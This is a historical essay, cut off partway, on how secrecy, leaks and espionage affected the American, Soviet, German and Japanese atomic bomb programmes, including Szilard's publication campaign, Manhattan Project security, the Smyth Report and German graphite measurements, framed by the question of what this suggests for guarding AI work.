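# Secrecy and espionage in national atomic bomb programmes, and what they suggest for AI

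## What building an atomic bomb required and what could be kept secret

An atomic bomb draws its energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. Five states looked into building one during the Second World War: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. Only the United States built one before the war ended. It did so through the Manhattan Project, a secret programme that the Army ran from 1942 and that British scientists joined. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, after its spies passed it documents from inside the American project. People still disagree about how much the secrecy and the spying mattered, and the question now interests people deciding how closely to guard work on artificial intelligence (AI).

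Did American and British secrecy delay their rivals, and did espionage save those rivals time? Both questions are about knowledge, which was only part of what building a bomb required.

### The physics in brief

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that a uranium nucleus can break into two roughly equal pieces when struck by a neutron, an uncharged particle found in nuclei. This process, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, usually two, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy. Those neutrons can split further nuclei, which release more neutrons, creating a chain reaction. A chain reaction produces heat and power when it is controlled and can cause an explosion when it is not.

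An atomic bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction. In practice this meant either fairly pure uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. More than 99% is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own. The two are isotopes, meaning atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Plutonium-239 is an isotope of plutonium, an artificial element that American chemists first isolated in 1941.

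Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Chemical methods cannot separate two isotopes of one element, so an enrichment plant has to use the difference in their mass, which is little more than 1%. Each step enriches the uranium only slightly, so the plant has to repeat the process a great many times. The plutonium route avoids isotope separation. Inside a reactor, which runs a controlled chain reaction, some of the common uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it, though the radiation forces them to work by remote control. A reactor that runs on natural uranium also needs a moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. A bomb has to work with fast neutrons, because with slow ones the material would blow itself apart before much of it had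 reacted.

A uranium bomb can simply fire one piece of fissile material into another down a gun barrel. Plutonium from a reactor tends to start reacting too early for that method, so a plutonium bomb needs implosion, in which explosives squeeze the material inward from all sides. Implosion was the hardest problem in designing the wartime bombs.

### Five programmes and one full commitment

The American government spent little on the atomic bomb at first. In October 1939, President Roosevelt learned of a letter from Albert Einstein warning him about uranium bombs, and he set up a committee. Its first outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts American spending at about $15 million up to late 1942 and more than a hundred times as much over the next three years.

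Much of the push came from Britain. Two refugee physicists there, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out in 1940 that a bomb might need little enough uranium-235 to be practical. In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD reported that a bomb was possible in about two years. According to Ord, the head of the American committee filed this report away, and a physicist from the British programme had to fly over to ask why nobody had responded. In Gosling's less dramatic account, Vannevar Bush, who ran war research for Roosevelt, saw a draft that July through a liaison office in London and took the findings to the President in October. Either way, the British report turned the American effort around. Britain could not afford the plants while fighting for survival, so it sent its scientists to the American project instead.

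Germany had started earlier than either. Its army took over uranium research in September 1939, then gave it up in early 1942 to concentrate on weapons that promised quicker results. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole wartime programme cost 10 million Marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket, and argues that Germany never began a bomb project. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks whether Germany tried to build a bomb depends on what one means by trying.

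The Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a uranium commission in July 1940, but the German invasion of June 1941 stopped the work. It resumed in 1943 with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, and became a very large programme only after Hiroshima. Japan moved even more slowly. Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* describes how a general became interested in fission after a chance conversation with the physicist Yoshio Nishina on a train in the summer of 1940, but did not request a proper study until the following April. The Japanese navy later approached another physicist, Bunsaku Arakatsu, who doubted that anyone could finish a bomb before the war ended. The navy replied that it could use the bomb in the next war, according to the Nuclear Museum, an American museum of nuclear history.

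### Where the money and the labour went

From the discovery of fission to the end of August 1945 the United States spent $1.83 billion on the bomb, by Ord's count, or roughly $30 billion in 2016 dollars. That equalled about nine days of American war spending. He breaks the cost down as follows, using accounts that run to the end of 1945:

| Item | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | 60% |
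| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (weapon design) | 4% |
| Research and development | 4% |
| Bombers and aircrew training | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 1% |

About 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went on making fissile material. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013), a historian using the same accounts, points out that this fits badly with the usual story, which is mostly about Los Alamos, with the factories as an afterthought. He also finds that nearly three quarters of the total went on plant and the rest on operations.

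The labour figures are similar. The project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, of whom a couple of thousand were at Los Alamos. Turnover was high (construction at Hanford lost about a fifth of its workforce every month), so the total number who worked on the project was far higher. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates 485,000 by August 1945. The estimate is rough because it assumes a constant replacement rate of about 17% a month.

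A rival with a complete set of American blueprints would still have had to find the uranium, build the plants and staff them. The Soviet case seems to bear this out. The Soviets had stolen documents, yet Wellerstein mentions estimates that some 600,000 people worked on their bomb.

But the cost of the American project is an imperfect guide to what a bomb required, because it includes a lot of hedging. The project pursued several enrichment methods and both kinds of bomb at once, because nobody knew which would work in time. The uranium bomb cost about three times as much as the plutonium bomb, and the process yielded fewer weapons. A state that knew in advance which approaches to skip could have saved a lot of money.

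The other reason is that a task's cost does not show how much it affects the finishing date. All the scientific work, theoretical and practical, took only 8% of the budget, but first-rate scientists were scarce, and no budget could have produced many more of them by 1945. The Americans finished their first uranium bomb and their first plutonium bomb within three days of each other, even though the two had posed very different problems. A project's finishing date depends on its critical path, the chain of tasks that takes longest. Information brings that date forward only if it shortens a task on the critical path, whatever that task costs.

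### Five kinds of knowledge

A rival might lack any of five kinds of knowledge, and a document conveys some of them far better than others.

1. *That a bomb is feasible.* Ord describes this as a single bit of information and one of the most important secrets of all. A government without it has to stake a fortune on a project that may come to nothing. A document can convey it in one line, although the reader still has to believe the line. After Hiroshima nobody needed the document.

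2. *Which route works.* Documents carry this very well, because the content is short and a competent reader can check it. British scientists measured graphite wrongly and ruled it out as a moderator until the Americans corrected them. The Americans had their own blind spot about fast neutrons. Ord has them ignoring the idea for two years, which may be too strong, but an official American review in May 1941 did still discuss a bomb only in terms of slow neutrons. And some of this knowledge nobody had. The Manhattan Project gave up on enrichment by centrifuge, which small teams later turned into by far the most efficient method.

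3. *How to run the processes.* This covers the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the plants, which Wellerstein considers the really hard part. A document conveys some of it. The first Hanford reactor shut down soon after it started, in September 1944, because xenon, a by-product of fission, was absorbing too many neutrons. One sentence would have warned the next builder. At Oak Ridge, trouble in manufacturing the membranes for one enrichment plant held up its start until January 1945, and there a sentence would have helped much less.

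4. *How to design the weapon.* Drawings and calculations can convey most of a design, and a spy can copy them. They spare a rival a long search, though the rival still has to make the parts and find out whether they work.

5. *Tacit knowledge.* This is skill and judgement that people gain by practice and that documents do not fully convey. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, in a chapter with Graham Spinardi, gives the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do and hardly anyone can explain.

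The people who planned Los Alamos badly underestimated how much they would have to learn by doing. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the design's theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered around 3,000, according to MacKenzie. Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of it came from jobs the planners had expected to be trivial. For instance, the designers had assumed that they could more or less buy a suitable gun from the military.

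It is harder to say how much of this could not have been learned from documents. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, describes the second American weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore in 1952. Its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests fizzled. These failures are limited evidence for tacit knowledge, because the Livermore group was deliberately trying new designs and new materials, which the Los Alamos papers would not have covered. The cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, is a clearer case. Its inventors at Berkeley published a great deal about it in the 1930s, but builders elsewhere often failed unless they could hire someone from Berkeley.

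Tacit knowledge can also become written knowledge. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how Iranian engineers lost many centrifuges before they discovered that sweat from the assemblers' bare hands was unbalancing them. She offers this as an example of tacit knowledge, but once somebody has learned that assemblers should wear gloves, they can write it down. Probably a fair amount of what passes for tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has yet thought to write down. Dennis himself claims only that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He does not think the lack of it will stop a determined state.

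### Secrecy, espionage and open assistance

Here, secrecy means withholding knowledge and taking steps to protect it. Espionage means taking knowledge without the holder's consent. Open assistance means that the holder willingly hands it over, by sending reports, training foreign students or selling equipment. This assistance is open between giver and receiver but may be hidden from everyone else. For example, Britain's gift of the MAUD report to the United States was open assistance, even though the report was secret.

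Assistance can bring in people, along with their tacit knowledge, whereas spies mostly send documents. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos and spied for the Soviet Union, allows an unusually direct comparison, because Britain later had Fuchs himself to help with its bomb, while the Soviet Union had only his documents. Dennis concludes that both countries still had to reinvent many of the American skills, so even having one well-informed person was evidently not enough.

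### A comparison with a history that did not happen

A rival can also work things out alone, so the value of a secret depends on how long the rival would have needed to find it unaided. After news of fission reached physicists in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer independently saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. American scientists worked out in May 1940 that a reactor could make material for a bomb. German scientists had the same idea in July, and the British had it by early 1941. Hiding the idea from the Germans or the British could have gained the Americans only months, and stealing it would have saved either of them about as little time. Soviet scientists, however, learned of plutonium and its use in a bomb only in 1943, through espionage, according to Ord.

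For espionage, the quantity to estimate is the time saved:

time saved = (date of success without the stolen information) − (date of actual success)

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and we cannot observe when it would have done so without information from its spies. The effect of secrecy is hard to measure for the same reason. Germany had no bomb in 1945, but that alone does not show that American secrecy held it back, since Germany also spent about two hundred times as much on the V-2 as on uranium. We would have to know how Germany would have fared if it had been able to read the American results.

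Popp and colleagues assess whether Germany could have built an atomic bomb by taking the costs, workforce and timetable of two real projects, the Manhattan Project and the V-2, and asking what Germany could have matched. They conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach, and that a few plutonium bombs were barely conceivable if a forceful project had begun by about the middle of 1940. This conclusion relies on the assumption that Germany would have needed roughly what the Americans needed. A programme with someone else's results might have needed less, and estimating the value of espionage requires working out how much less.

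## What American and British secrecy kept hidden, 1939–1946

What rivals could learn about the bomb changed greatly between 1939 and 1946. For the first year and a half, physicists published nearly everything they learned about fission. They published almost nothing for the next five years, and then the American government released a book on the subject.

### Szilard's campaign of 1939

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, and the idea frightened him from the start. He patented it and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history based on physicists' papers and interviews, his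 British colleagues suspected that he wanted the patent for the money and thought the reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

Szilard's secret was easy to keep in those years because hardly anyone else was thinking about the question. Ord counts one other person who had the idea before the discovery of fission, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. After news of fission broke in January 1939, three more physicists had the idea within about a week. Szilard had planned to warn two of them, Fermi and Joliot-Curie, but a bad cold delayed him. It was now too late to hide the idea, but physicists could still keep their measurements secret, because nobody yet knew whether each fission released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going.

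Szilard was by then in New York, where he raised the idea of secrecy with Fermi at Columbia University. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the possibility was real. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own fission research but not secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March it published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

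The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked this but agreed to abide by the majority and asked the journal to wait.

Over the next two weeks Szilard's friends came surprisingly close to getting the whole field to cooperate. A rival group in Washington promised to withhold its papers. Two leading British physicists backed the plan and expected the main British journals to cooperate. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted it would work but drafted a letter asking his institute to comply. Under the plan, physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had been first, and the cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts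 privately.

They still needed the French to agree, but Joliot-Curie refused in the first week of April. Weart reconstructs his reasons from his colleagues' recollections. He disliked scientific secrecy on principle. He also expected somebody to break such an unusual pact, since he knew of only two people behind it, both refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. Joliot-Curie's team hoped to develop nuclear power and needed to publish first to attract money for it. He doubted that papers circulating privately in four countries could be kept from the Germans. He also thought the news was already out, because an American news service had reported in February that the Washington group had seen neutrons from uranium. The group had seen only a few delayed neutrons, which could not sustain a chain reaction.

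After his refusal, Columbia also published. A second French paper, on 22 April, estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, three scientists wrote to the authorities, two of them to the War Office. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences, though he is less sure of this.

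If Joliot-Curie had agreed, the German letters might have come later, though it is hard to say by how much. Two groups had detected the neutrons within weeks of each other, and every nuclear physicist knew about fission. But Weart points out that only a few laboratories had both the equipment and the interest to do the experiment. A delay of months seems more likely than one of years.

### The journals go quiet

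Szilard had failed to stop scientists publishing on fission. The outbreak of war in September 1939 stopped those in Britain, France and Germany, but those in the United States carried on. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to act, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications. In April 1940 an admiral observing one of the committee's meetings suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

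Szilard was already doing so. He had held back his own paper, finished in February, which concluded that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He also objected to publishing Fermi's measurements on graphite. Fermi reluctantly kept them secret, which later mattered for Germany. In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper that predicted plutonium, though Turner had not realised it described a route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not exist, and persuaded Turner to delay publication.

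On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step in the process Turner had predicted, but they had not connected it with fission. Physicists, including some in Britain, protested its publication.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just become head of a National Research Council subcommittee on uranium papers. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors and asked them to send anything about fission to the subcommittee before printing it. The scheme was voluntary, and Breit said he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within a few weeks it covered all American fission research. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told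 Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. Szilard's arguments had changed little since then, but the German army was now overrunning France.

The new system passed a more important test the following winter, when Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovered plutonium. The group submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war, according to a review in *Inference* (2021) of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy.

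The neptunium letter probably did less damage than the protesters feared. According to Ord, Soviet physicists took no notice of it for three years and found it only after spies had drawn their attention to plutonium. A published clue is of little use to readers who do not know what it points to, and even McMillan and Abelson had missed the significance of their own result.

The lack of published research was itself a clue. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, searched foreign journals for work on fission and found that nobody in Britain, America or Germany had published any for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library. He inferred that these countries were secretly working on a bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet nuclear research.

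Ord dates this inference to 1940, when the names of prominent American scientists began to disappear from the journals. Somebody may have drawn it then, but it can't have been widely accepted, because Flerov had already failed to convince his colleagues and Soviet officials when he wrote to Stalin. A review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books notes that it isn't clear Flerov's letter changed much by itself. Flerov could infer from the missing papers that other countries thought a bomb worth pursuing, but not whether it would work or how to make one.

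It is not obvious what the Americans could have done about this. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but a physicist who had moved to secret work had no harmless papers to send. The problem also went beyond journals. In early 1945 seven Indian scientists on an official visit asked to tour the uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee. Security officers looked for the leak, and the visitors told them that any technical person could have deduced what was happening. The episode appears in *Documents from Restricted Data*, a collection of archive papers from Wellerstein's research for his book.

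### Secrecy inside the Manhattan Project

President Roosevelt approved the full project in March 1942 on condition of "absolute secrecy". Its leaders gradually took this to mean that they should hide even the existence of a secret project. Their main method was compartmentalisation, which meant telling each worker only what the job required. General Leslie Groves, the project's head, called it "the very heart of security".

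The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, describes how far compartmentalisation went. Engineers divided plant blueprints so that no recipient could work out the overall purpose. Contractors had to make and assemble equipment in different places, and plant managers split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. In June 1943 Groves agreed with Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, which people at Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange information and on what subjects. Within Los Alamos, Oppenheimer sought a compromise between Groves's rule and the free discussion that most of the scientists wanted. Many of them complained that compartmentalisation slowed the work.

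The project also used cover names and cover stories. It called Los Alamos Site Y, Compton A. H. Comas, and Bohr, who joined after escaping from Denmark, Nicholas Baker. It gave workers at one of the Oak Ridge enrichment plants a plausible but false explanation of what the plant did.

In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or several other materials. Compliance was voluntary. Groves had feared that the request might do more harm than good, and it did tell every editor in the country which words were sensitive. Security staff checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. They let local papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford report some news, such as the Army's purchases of land, because a complete blackout would have drawn more attention. Some stories still got through. In late 1943 several Tennessee newspapers quoted the head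 of the state's draft office describing secret work at Oak Ridge on a weapon that might end the war.

Leaks from the American bomb project were common. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, cites the project's official history, which reports that security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943 onwards. They also took corrective action over more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for handling secrets, and dealt with about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental, and some suspected leaks were not leaks at all. In 1943, for instance, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet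 from a Bible college in Chicago.

The figure of 1,500 is hard to interpret. Wellerstein estimates that 485,000 people worked on the project, which would make it about one case for every 320 workers. The figure also counts only the leaks that officers noticed, so a more watchful service would have recorded more. And a search for loose talk mostly finds people who make no effort to hide it, so it would tend to miss spies.

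### Who stayed in the dark

The project's leaders wanted to keep it secret from the Axis powers, from the Soviet Union, and from Congress and the American public. The secrecy seems to have worked against the Axis. A committee overseeing the project reported in early 1944 that it had discovered no Axis espionage, only "suspicious indications", and no evidence of it emerged later in the war. Whether Germany would have acted differently if it had known more is a separate question.

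The project's leaders had good reason to worry about Congress, which could have cut off the money or forced a public debate. Germany probably couldn't have stopped the project by learning of it. At first the Army paid for the work out of general engineering funds. This became impractical when the estimate for the 1945 financial year reached $600 million, so officials briefed seven congressional leaders during 1944. Those leaders got the money approved without telling most of their colleagues what it was for.

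Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, was less cooperative. In February 1945 he threatened to oppose the budget and to air the rumours he had heard, including one that a barrel of the new material would destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, persuaded him to drop his objections in return for a visit to some of the project's sites, and Engel toured Oak Ridge with four colleagues in May.

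Wellerstein (2013), in *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy*, disputes the Army's later claim that the bomb was the war's best-kept secret. He cites press leaks and an "open secret" among Washington politicians and journalists that the Army was working on an atomic weapon. But the rumours never led to a public debate or an informed vote, which the project's leaders most wanted to avoid.

The secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, though officials at first took the espionage cases they uncovered as a sign that it was working. In early 1943 American agents found that Communists at the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted those it could and kept them under observation. The authorities broke up further operations at Berkeley and Chicago in 1944, but the Soviet agent in Chicago had already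 obtained a good deal of technical information. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes a 1944 page of the project's internal history that credits prompt action with preventing the loss of "any substantial amount" of information.

Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Security staff there read mail and listened to telephone calls, but they caught no spies (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). Fuchs came under suspicion only in 1949, after American codebreakers in the Venona programme had decrypted Soviet cables.

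### Why nobody caught the Los Alamos spies

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what the atomic spies might teach people working on AI, attributes the spies' success to divided counter-intelligence, the priorities of the project's leaders and their need for scarce talent.

The FBI, the Army and the Navy shared responsibility for catching spies, and the Army divided its share among regional commands. John Lansdale, who ran security for the project from inside Army intelligence, had to ask each command for an officer who would report directly to him, bypassing the officer's own superiors. In the winter of 1943–44, Groves moved Lansdale's group into the project and took control of its counter-intelligence himself. The most damaging espionage at Los Alamos came after that, in late 1944 and early 1945. Divided authority is therefore probably not the main reason the Los Alamos spies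 escaped notice, although some division remained because the FBI was still a separate agency.

The essay argues that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight than about preventing espionage. This fits the effort they put into managing Congress. But the same security staff worked on both problems, so it is harder to show that this effort drew attention away from spies. Groves's preference for speed over security is better documented. He wrote that security decisions, including whom to clear, had to be guided by the need to complete the bomb, and that "speed of accomplishment was paramount".

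That preference shaped whom the project hired. In early 1942 the Navy refused to clear Compton because he had signed some political petitions. Vannevar Bush overruled the Navy, arguing partly that a scientist who already understood fission would be less of a risk inside the project, watched and sworn to secrecy, than outside it. The following year an Army investigator reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Groves ordered his clearance within weeks, calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

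A stricter rule that banned people with Communist connections might have kept out the most important spies. Fuchs had been a Communist activist in Germany, and Hall was a Communist who had worked as a labour organiser while at college, though investigators would have had to discover this. The ban would also have excluded Oppenheimer. Nobody knows how much longer the bomb would have taken without him, and Groves was unwilling to risk the delay.

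Compartmentalisation was not much of a safeguard either. The Los Alamos spies volunteered to spy and kept doing their ordinary jobs, which required them to know secrets. Compartmentalisation limits how much any one spy can betray, but it offers little protection when the spy is a physicist working on the bomb itself.

### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

The United States revealed that an atomic bomb was feasible when it destroyed Hiroshima with one on 6 August 1945. Stalin set up a special committee on 20 August to build a bomb and turned the Soviet project into a high-priority industrial effort, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*.

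Besides proving that an atomic bomb was feasible, the bombing showed Stalin how powerful the weapon was and that the Americans were willing to use it. Either of these could also have persuaded him to hurry. Because he learned all three things at once, the timing of his decision cannot show how much the proof of feasibility mattered.

After the war, some scientists argued that the only real secret had been that a bomb could be built. In the comments on *Why spy?*, Wellerstein traces their disagreement with Groves to different ideas of what secrecy was for. The scientists thought the aim was a permanent American monopoly, which was hopeless because physicists everywhere can study the same nature. Groves wanted to make a rival spend more money and take longer, so he had reason to protect many industrial details. His aim is the relevant one for judging how much secrecy delayed other programmes,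 and it implies that much was still worth hiding after Hiroshima.

Yet within a week of Hiroshima, Groves himself released much of what was still secret. The Smyth Report, by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, came out on 12 August 1945, and the government sold copies for 35 cents. It explained which methods of making fissile material had worked and roughly how, but left out implosion and various technical details. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012) recounts that Smyth, while preparing the Los Alamos chapter, told Oppenheimer that discussion of ordnance would be among the omissions.

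Smyth thought it most important to make clear how much the bomb had changed world politics, and his report argues that citizens of a free country needed the facts to decide what to do about it. Groves had a more practical reason for publishing. Thousands of people were about to leave the project, and reporters would question them. With an official account, they could talk about what was in it but risked prosecution if they went further. Officials also expected the Soviets to learn most of the contents anyway. British representatives objected strongly at a meeting on 2 August, and President Truman did not settle the matter until after both bombings.

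Historians disagree about how much the report helped the Soviet Union. Michael Gordin, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes at length, thinks Groves's critics were "more right than wrong". Groves had concentrated on protecting advanced technical details, while the critics thought a general outline of the American programme would save a rival time. Gordin thinks the Soviets used the report as a guide to methods of isotope separation, a checklist of problems to solve, and a textbook for thousands of engineers and workers new to the field. Ord agrees that it would have greatly helped most countries, but thinks it was relatively little use to the Soviets, who already had much of the information from spies. For them it mainly confirmed espionage reports that they did not entirely trust.

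These two views mostly concern different readers, so they conflict less than they seem to. The few scientists who saw the stolen documents probably learned little from the published report. But a government has to restrict stolen documents to protect its sources, whereas it can give a published report to anyone. The report could therefore inform engineers who had never heard of isotope separation, even though others in Moscow already knew about it. The Soviets printed a Russian translation, which circulated widely enough that Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn read it in a labour camp and later lectured on it to his fellow prisoners.

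Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* takes nearly the opposite view from Gordin's, calling the report "brilliantly misleading" because it concentrated on the physics and largely left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, which were harder. The omissions were real, but "misleading" seems too strong, because a reader who knows which routes succeeded can put all his chemists and engineers to work on those, even without instructions.

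One attempt to remove a detail from the report seems to have backfired. The first version, which the Army printed in about 1,000 copies, contained a sentence disclosing that an unforeseen poisoning effect, the problem that had shut down the first Hanford reactor, had nearly prevented the reactors there from operating. Somebody removed the sentence before Princeton University Press published its edition in September. The Russian translation mainly followed the Princeton edition but included the missing sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who examined the translation in 1948, concluded that a Soviet specialist had gone through the report in great detail.

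Ord goes further and writes that the discrepancy alerted the Soviets to the importance of poisoning. That is plausible, but the translation shows only that somebody had both texts and noticed the difference. Even without the discrepancy, the sentence made the danger clear enough, and the British edition of 1945 apparently still included it.

American physicists outside the project studied the Smyth Report just as closely. A group at the University of Pennsylvania, who had spent the war on radar and sonar, worked through the physics behind it in seminars and submitted a textbook in early 1946, within months of the report's release. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, the book's preface claimed that any physicist in the world could have worked out its contents from Smyth and the recent literature. Security concerns delayed publication until 1948. The group also agreed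 to drop their discussion of implosion, the main thing Smyth had left out, according to a recollection in Princeton Alumni Weekly by the son of one of them.

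## Whether secrecy slowed Germany and Japan

Neither Germany nor Japan came close to building an atomic bomb before the war ended. American secrecy may have been one of the reasons, but both countries had many other problems, and it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

Ord describes the wartime programmes as "something of a natural experiment", since all five powers attempted the same task at about the same time. In a good natural experiment, circumstances vary only one factor. But there were only five programmes, and they differed in money, uranium, scientists and exposure to bombing. There was also no suitable country to compare with Germany, meaning a similar one that could read the American results. Britain could read many of them but joined the American project, and the Soviet Union had spies but did most of its work after the war.

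The comparison is more useful for single steps than for whole programmes. Several teams tested graphite as a moderator, for instance, and several had to choose a reactor layout. Where one team went wrong while another kept the right answer secret, we can at least ask what difference that answer would have made.

### Graphite

Graphite looks like the best evidence that secrecy hurt Germany. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got a very low figure, so graphite might work as a moderator. At Szilard's urging, Fermi reluctantly kept the result secret. The following January, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg got a much higher figure, and German physicists turned to heavy water, which was extremely scarce. Weart thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

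Bothe and Jensen stacked graphite blocks made by Siemens into a sphere 110 cm across, put a neutron source in the middle, and measured how far slow neutrons spread before the graphite absorbed them. The neutrons typically spread 36 cm, but Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading theorist, had predicted about 61 cm. To see whether impurities were responsible, they burned some of the graphite and tested the ash. The ash absorbed too little to explain the gap, so they concluded that the carbon itself was responsible. They put its absorption at 7.5 millibarns, give or take 1, where Heisenberg had predicted 3 (millibarns measure how likely a nucleus is to absorb a passing neutron). A colleague had calculated that a graphite reactor could not work if the figure was above 7.8.

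After the war Heisenberg said that Bothe had let air get between the blocks. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject this explanation because even 1% of air would have more than doubled the measured absorption. Using modern data, they estimate that the Siemens graphite absorbed 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 to 5.5 for the graphites Fermi's team considered and about 3.2 for pure carbon. The Siemens graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and some of the boron had escaped when Bothe burned the sample. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, a survey of wartime reactor experiments, still calls Bothe's conclusion an experimental error, although it was correct for the graphite he could get, if not for carbon itself.

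The figure Fermi withheld was 3.0 millibarns, which happened to equal the value Heisenberg had already predicted. Park and colleagues think Fermi's figure was itself a mistake, since a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. Publishing it could still have mattered a good deal, because a measurement by Fermi that matched Heisenberg's prediction would have given Bothe a strong reason to distrust his test of the ash.

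But other German physicists found the problem without Fermi's help. Georg Joos and Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen warned the army about boron in March 1940. In April 1941 Hanle reported that Bothe's graphite contained some, and that some of the boron could have been lost in the burning. The army circulated such reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's results directly. But the army knew of them, and in its February 1942 review of the uranium work it accepted that carbon probably absorbed less than Bothe had measured. It rejected graphite anyway, because it considered making anything purer "practically impossible".

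This was partly a matter of cost and supply. The purest graphite that industry could mass-produce came from petroleum coke, a by-product of oil refining. Siemens imported its coke from America until January 1940, then had to use worse material made from coal, when the German steel industry was also severely short of coke. The Americans succeeded largely because their physicists came across an unusually clean coke from a Pennsylvania oil company in the winter of 1941–42. Park and colleagues conclude that a graphite reactor was infeasible for Germany in 1942.

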